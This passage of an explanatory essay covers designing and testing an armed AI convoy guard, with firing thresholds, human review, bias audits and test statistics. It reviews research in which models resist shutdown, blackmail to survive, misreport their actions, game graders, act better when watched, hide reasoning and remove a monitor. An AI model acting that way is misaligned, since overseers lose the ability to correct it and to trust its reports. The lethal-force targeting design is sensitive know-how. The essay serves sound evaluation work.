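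If c is 1, the agent asks about cars whose probability is between 25 and 90 percent. If c is 2, it asks only between 50 and 80 percent. No combination of signs in the convoy gives a probability in that range, so the agent would never ask. It would fire at a car with all three signs, whose probability is just over 81 percent. If c is above about 2.9, asking isn't worthwhile at any probability. If the designer sets c too low, the agent will send the reviewer too many requests, so c should match the harm that asking causes.

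The grader should score what happens to the people after the agent asks for approval, whoever makes the final decision. If an approved shot counts as a success, the agent will learn to get approvals, perhaps by leaving out the hazard lights when it describes the car. If the agent isn't held responsible for what happens after it asks, it may ask at the last second to avoid a penalty. Training should also include cases where a car approaches and nobody replies to the agent, so that it practises moving away and shielding the convoy while it waits.

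Confident mistakes are harder to prevent, because training an agent to ask when it is unsure doesn't catch them. An agent that is 97 percent sure a harmless car is a threat won't ask about it. One remedy is to require the agent to ask whenever it encounters something rare in its training data, such as an ambulance from another country, even if it reports that it is sure.

The agent may also be unsure what its owner wants. It can ask before the convoy leaves, when waiting for an answer endangers nobody. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI told its models to reason about which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask when appropriate. A guard that follows this could ask in the depot whether it should protect people at a bus stop.

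### Whether trained values carry over to new situations

On the road, the agent will face cases that no simulation contained. If it has only memorised the right answers to its training cases, it may act unpredictably in new ones, so the designer needs to know whether training in one setting changes behaviour in another.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic. Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this was largely because nearly all of the safety training had consisted of conversations, while in the tests the models acted on their own with tools. The researchers retrained older models in several ways and measured how often each one blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

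The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a very similar temptation and resisted it. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then trained it on new transcripts in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1 percent.

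A quite different dataset, in which a human user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 85 million. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19 percent. The advice-trained model also did best on a separate, broader audit. Training on the temptations themselves lowered the score on similar temptations without a comparable improvement in the audit, so a developer could easily conclude by mistake that this training had fixed the problem.

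Training on a large set of texts about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, also cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later trial-and-error training.

For the guard, this suggests adding cases in which the model advises a human sentry at a checkpoint and explains why one driver should be spared and another stopped. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the training may transfer less well than it did in Anthropic's tests. Blackmail is wrong in all of those tests, so a model can pass by learning to refuse. The guard has to learn when shooting at the car is right, because if it learned only to refuse, it would let every bomber through.

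In the research-sabotage test from the same experiments, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. A firm that renames a well-behaved model "Sentinel" may therefore lose some of its good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they worked mainly with smaller models and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

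Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier finding that some training carries over much better than the rest, but Lindsey was describing the general experience of a company that already knew about the better methods. The guard's designer should expect some of the training to fail on the road, possibly including important parts.

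Trial-and-error training can also teach the agent to please the grader. As long as the grader is right, an agent that spares harmless drivers because it values their lives will behave the same as one that spares them to avoid losing points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell such models apart.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The researchers put the claims in training documents because a model that reads them in a prompt may suspect a test and answer accordingly.

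They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. So the late version could look more honest than the early one or much less honest, depending on what it believed about its grader. Safety training, which these versions had not received, might have reduced the effect. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others.

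The result is troubling if the agent is an armed guard, because no grader scores what it does on the road. An agent that spared people to earn points in training may have no stable reason to spare them once the points stop, or it may behave well only where it expects someone to check the footage. The usual remedy is to add training cases in which the wrong motive leads to the wrong action. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may fail, since a model that predicts the grader correctly will score well on the new cases too. Reading the agent's reasoning may not expose the motive either. The late o3 version often wrote out its choice openly, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

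A governor written in ordinary code can block a shot when certainty is below the minimum, whatever motive the agent has learned, but only if the agent can't alter the code or its measurements. OpenAI's agent removed a monitor it had access to, so the guard's governor should run on separate hardware, with its own sensor for distance and speed.

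## Test whether the agent follows the priorities

A governor can block some bad shots, but the owner still has to find out what the trained agent does when it has a choice. Researchers have put language models in charge of simulated armies, drones and nuclear arsenals. Most of these experiments measure how readily a model uses force against a known rival, whereas the convoy's guard has to decide whether the people in the car are enemies.

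### What models have done in simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated air conflicts. In each, one model played all six invented countries for 14 turns, and each country chose up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. Five of the actions were strikes on plainly civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Llama 3.1 ordered at least one of these strikes in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 such strikes per simulation, respectively, out of at most 252 actions.

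All three models also struck targets with both civilian and military uses, such as ports and power stations, about 15 to 17 times per simulation. Those strikes can be lawful if the attacker weighs the civilian harm properly. The models accepted more harm as the conflict went on, with expected civilian casualties per strike on civilian and dual-use targets rising from about 17 in the first four turns to about 28 in the last five.

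Half of the 30 actions were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression. The simulation also left out uncertainty about information, so a model that bombed the refugee camp did so after the prompt had identified it as one. The experiment therefore tests whether models respect a legal limit, and an agent that fails this test would be dangerous even with perfect sensors. It does not test whether models can recognise harmless people.

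Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) came somewhat closer. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

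GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have thought it restrained. This matters for testing an agent that guards a road, because a guard there always has a deadline.

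Payne's simulation also included accidents. Occasionally the program replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told the change was unintended. The opponent had to choose a response to a move that looked deliberate, much as the guard has to interpret a driver who swerves. But the opponent always faced an armed rival in a crisis, so the game had no equivalent of a family in a car.

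*Age of LLM* (2026) describes a third experiment, a two-player war game in which players receive an alert about an incoming nuclear launch only if they can currently see an enemy missile silo. None of the 46 matches that ended in a launch met that condition, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would have reacted to an alert or whether they would have fired back on a false one.

The same model can also give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 76 crises, repeating each prompt five times with the options in a random order. All five answers were the same for only 43 percent of the prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. If the guard is this inconsistent, one run of each test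 case will show little about how it acts on the road.

### A model's survival against other people's needs

The guard should never kill anyone solely to save the escort vehicle, so its owner needs to know whether the guard puts its own survival first. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 142 scenarios in which a simulated human gives an agent a decision about itself. In one, a hospital's pharmacy agent finds that its dose checks are faulty and has to file a safety report that will get the agent restricted or shut down.

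In 26 percent of the runs, the agent tried to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The rate ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models from the same company also differed widely. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest. The agent blocked what the human needed in 24 percent of runs when it faced permanent deletion and in 12 percent when it faced restriction.

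Some of this behaviour protected other people. A coding agent resisted uninstalling itself in 10 percent of runs, but in 54 percent when its memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. A guard could similarly protect its escort vehicle because the four people behind it need the vehicle. To tell whether the guard is protecting them or itself, a tester can threaten the vehicle when the convoy is present and again when the vehicle is parked alone. In the second case, the guard can't justify shooting at an occupied car as a way to protect the convoy.

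Attacking to survive is rarer in the published results, but it has happened. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), pairs of software agents in a simulated world ran short of energy and could share it or attack each other for it. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Neither these victims nor the pharmacy's patients looked like attackers, so the experiments test whether an agent is selfish, not whether it mistakes a harmless person for a threat.

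### The closest test of misidentification

Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, gave language models control of four simulated drones that defended an area against four intruders. In some of the games, a bird and two civilian drones also flew towards the area. The models received each object's position, speed and picture, and chose which objects to chase. A defending drone that hit anything was lost.

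GPT-6.1 Sol lost no defenders to harmless objects in ten games. When it commanded a team, it sent a defender after a bird or civilian drone in 2 of the 361 decisions in which it saw one. The cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite controlled three teams, and each lost between three and five of its 20 defenders over five games. Eleven of those 12 losses were to civilian drones.

The researchers then replaced the intruders' pictures with pictures of real drones built from stuffed birds. The disguise was poor, since two of the four pictures showed the drone in someone's hand and one showed it on an office desk. GPT-6.1 Sol nevertheless ignored intruders in about 60 percent of its decisions, up from 1 percent in one of the two teams it controlled and 16 percent in the other. The first team destroyed 4 of 20 intruders, down from 20, and the second destroyed 2 of 20, down from 14.

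Adding one sentence to the prompt, warning that intruders might be disguised as birds, reduced the share of intruders that GPT-6.1 Sol ignored to 0 and 25 percent. The warning helped Gemini much less. Anyone who uses such a warning should also count how many real birds the model chases, because the warning could make it mistake them for intruders.

This experiment tests misidentification and counts both kinds of error, but it used stock images instead of views from a moving camera and covered only five starting positions. It also gave no weight to the harmless objects themselves. Ramming a civilian drone mattered only because the team lost a defender, so the results can't show how much harm to a bystander a model will accept to protect its side.

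### Find where the agent switches to force

A tester can measure that weight by changing the probability of an attack while everything else stays the same. The agent should hold fire at low probabilities and fire at high ones. At the point where it switches, it treats the two expected harms as equal, so 4p = 2k(1 − p), which gives

k = 2p / (1 − p)

If the guard switches at 71 percent, its harm weight is about 5. The table gives the weight for other switching points and shows how much the weight would change if the switching point were off by three percentage points in either direction.

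| The agent switches at | Implied k | If the measurement is off by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| 71% | 4.9 | 4.3 to 5.7 |
| 90% | 18 | 13 to 27 |
| 95% | 38 | 23 to 98 |

The method works well for the weights that the convoy's owner is likely to choose but badly for very cautious agents. Since models are inconsistent, the tester should run many different scenes at each probability and take the probability at which the agent fires half the time as its switching point. How sharply the agent switches also matters, because an agent that fires at 20 percent of the cars with a 40 percent chance of attacking will kill people it should spare, even if its switching point is right.

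In this part of the test, the agent must have only two choices. If it can also warn the driver or block the road, it may hold fire because those options are better, and the formula would then overstate how much weight it gives to strangers. The tester can restore the other measures later and check that the agent uses them first.

The test needs two versions, one that states the probability and one that shows only the signs. Suppose that in the second version the agent fires at a car that has set off the alarm and ignored the warning. The true probability is 46 percent, so if the agent has estimated it correctly, its k is at most 1.7. But if it believes the probability is 81 percent, its k could be as high as 8.5, and the fault is in its estimate, which retraining its values would not correct.

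**Stakes.** The tester next changes the number of people at risk. With eight people in the convoy instead of four, an agent with a k of 5 should switch at 56 percent. If it still switches at 71 percent, its implied k has doubled to 10, which suggests it has learned a fixed threshold instead of weighing the number of lives at risk. The tester then uses a bus with 40 passengers to check the owner's minimum certainty of 50 percent. The formula alone would permit firing at 20 percent, so an agent that fires at 30 percent is ignoring the minimum.

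**Deadline.** The tester then shortens the time available without changing the chance that force will work. If that chance is 70 percent and no time remains for another check, the right switching point at k = 5 is 78 percent. An agent that switches at 60 percent when rushed is acting as if k were about 2.1, so it gives a stranger's life less than half the weight it should. GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games is a good reason to test for this.

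Ten probabilities, three convoy sizes and two deadlines make 60 combinations. With 50 scenes for each, the test takes 3,000 runs, which is practical in simulation.

### Include cases where holding back is wrong

If every car in the test is harmless, a guard that never fires will get a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that language models choose inaction in moral dilemmas more often than people do. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Refusing may be the right answer to that question, but a guard that refuses to answer doesn't fire, so the tester should score its refusal as a decision to hold fire.

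For example, a test could include 100 cars with a 20 percent chance of attacking and 100 with a 95 percent chance. If force always works and k is 5, the expected weighted harm is:

| Agent | Cars at 20% | Cars at 95% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never fires** | 80 | 380 | 460 |
| **Always fires** | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| **Fires only above 71%** | 80 | 50 | 130 |

The tester should still report the two columns separately, because a single total can hide a serious fault. An agent that always fires would get quite a good total if nearly all the test cars were at 95 percent.

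A study of weather advice shows why tests should count both errors. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested whether an AI assistant tells people that all is calm during an official severe-weather alert. Once the assistant could see the alerts, it never did this under either of two prompts. But when there was no alert, it raised some alarm in 87.5 percent of cases under the plainer prompt and in none under the prompt written for the product. The two prompts would have looked equally safe in a test that counted only missed warnings.

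### Change only who the driver is

The owner decided that ethnicity and home district should not affect the guard's decision. A tester can check whether they do by copying "shooter bias" experiments, which resemble the picture tests that Bolinger cites. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* describes the most common version, in which participants see a person holding an object and must quickly press "Shoot" for a gun or "Don't Shoot" for something harmless.

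The results depend on the time limit. With 630 milliseconds to respond, the bias appears mainly in mistakes: participants shoot unarmed Black people more often than unarmed white people. With 850 milliseconds, participants make the right decision more often but take longer to spare an unarmed Black person than an unarmed white person. *Pulling away from the trigger* found no racial difference for unarmed people, but its participants were more likely to shoot armed Black men than armed white men. A tester should therefore include real attackers from each group and both short and long deadlines. A guard's equivalent of a slow response might be to ask for a second camera view before sparing drivers from one district but not from another.

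*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of eleven language models. The models rated the urgency of emergency calls on a five-level scale, in English and in Chinese. The calls came in 15 pairs that differed in one detail, such as whether the caller mentioned a suspect's Islamic dress. That detail changed the rating by an average of 0.015 levels when the call described violence in progress and 0.207 levels when the threat was ambiguous. Every shift of half a level or more came from an ambiguous call.

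The direction of the effect also varied by scene. Signs that a man was Muslim made an abandoned bag on the subway seem more urgent, by 0.385 levels in English, but made a man loitering near a monument seem less urgent, by 0.233. Averaging the two would have hidden most of the effect. The convoy's tester should therefore check each kind of scene separately and use cars near the action threshold, where a small bias can change the decision.

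Each pair shows the agent the same car, speed and response to the warning light, and changes only the driver's appearance or a sticker identifying the district. The test for bias uses the pairs in which the agent fires at one driver and spares the other. Suppose this happens in 60 of 1,000 pairs, and in 45 of them the agent shoots the driver from the poor district. Without bias, the split should be close to 30 and 30, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

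A standard measure can then separate bias from poor eyesight. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* calculates a person's readiness to see a weapon as

c = −0.5 × (z(hits) + z(false alarms))

where z converts a rate into its distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose the guard fires at 90 percent of attackers and 10 percent of harmless drivers from one district, and at 95 and 20 percent from another. The value of c is 0 for the first and about −0.4 for the second. The guard distinguishes attackers from harmless drivers about equally well in both, but it needs less evidence to shoot people from the second district.

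The tester can also change whom the guard protects. Jensen and colleagues tested models on crises that were identical except for the countries involved. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The researchers point out that such differences may reflect the countries' real policies. A guard has no such reason to fire sooner when protecting a mining company than when protecting an aid agency on the same road.

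### How many trials are enough

A tester who sees no mistakes in n independent trials can say with 95 percent confidence that the agent attacks harmless people at a rate below about 3/n. This is because an agent with a rate of r has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of making no mistakes, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/r. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmless cars if the agent makes no mistakes, about 4,700 if it makes one, and about 6,300 if it makes two.

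Small tests prove little. Fadurudeen found no false reassurance in 66 cases, but the true rate could be as high as 5.5 percent (the formula gives 4.5 percent because it considers only the upper limit). GPT-4o's percentages in the survival experiment match five attacks in six trials. GPT-4.1 never attacked, but if it also had six trials, its true attack rate could be more than a third.

Even a guard that follows its rule exactly will make some mistakes. Firing only when all three signs are present kills the people in about 1 in 830 harmless cars, so 3,000 trials should produce three or four mistaken attacks. The tester should compare the agent's mistakes with that figure. A guard that follows the rule would make eight or more mistakes only about 3 percent of the time, so that many would suggest that the agent is firing on weaker evidence than the rule allows.

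The trials also have to be independent. An agent that misreads a scene once will probably misread it again, so running 30 scenes 100 times each gives far less information than 3,000 independent trials. If the correlation between runs of the same scene is 0.5, the formula for agreeing reports gives the equivalent of roughly 59 independent results, and a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 5 percent. Testers therefore learn more from new roads, drivers and weather than from repeats. Jensen and colleagues avoid counting repeats as independent by treating each scenario, not each response, as the unit of analysis.

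Ordinary trials, however many, don't show how the agent will handle an opponent who looks for its weak points. GPT-6.1 Sol's good record against undisguised intruders did not predict how it would handle stuffed birds. The owner should pay people to search for scenes that fool the guard and report those results separately, because they show what can go wrong but not how often it will.

### Agents that recognise the test

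An agent may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55.1 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it stated that it was a test. GPT-4o's attack rate in the survival experiment fell from 83 to 17 percent when the prompt described the world as a game. But telling agents in *SurvAIval* that they were in an evaluation only reduced self-preservation from 68 to 60 percent, and two models that called almost every run a test still protected themselves.

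The effect evidently depends on the model and the task, so the owner has to measure it for the guard. The owner can do this by telling the guard in half of the runs that the scene is a drill, then comparing its switching points with and without that message. If it switches at 71 percent in drills and 55 percent otherwise, the 55 percent figure is the better guide to what it will do on the road.

The owner can also connect the agent to the cameras of real convoys with human guards, leave its gun disconnected without telling it, and record when it tries to fire. Real traffic has none of the oddities that reveal a simulation. But only about 30 of 3,000 approaches would be attacks, so this test gives a useful upper limit on how often the agent fires at bystanders but only a rough estimate of how often it fails to fire at attackers.

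Testers should record what the agent does rather than rely on what it says it would do. In the *SurvAIval* runs that showed self-preservation, the agents' words matched their actions only 43 percent of the time. In 35 percent, the agent promised a step and never took it, and in another 9 percent it falsely claimed to have taken one. A log of its commands is not always enough either. In 13 percent of these runs, the agent used the right tool but changed what it submitted, for example by leaving important facts out of a report. So the convoy's tester should read the messages the guard sends to its human reviewer and compare them with the video.

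The models in Payne's games also announced one thing and did another. Claude's actions usually matched its announcements when little was at stake, but 60 to 70 percent of its more serious actions were more aggressive than it had announced. A tester who had compared the two only in minor disputes would have trusted Claude too much.

Reading the agent's reasoning can also expose such problems, but the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what models do. Zhang and colleagues add that the reasoning a model states can differ from what drives its actions. The owner should keep the guard off the road if it writes that it wants to fire before the reviewer notices the hazard lights. A written claim that it values every life equally is only weak evidence that it does.

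Paired scenes provide some of the missing evidence because they don't depend on the agent's explanation. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model the same facts twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed replacement. If its recommendation changes with its role, its own survival is affecting the decision, whatever reasons it gives. A tester can likewise run the guard's scene twice and record whether the guard fires each time. The two versions might differ only in whether a car's hazard lights are on, or in whether the escort vehicle in danger belongs to the guard's company or a rival.
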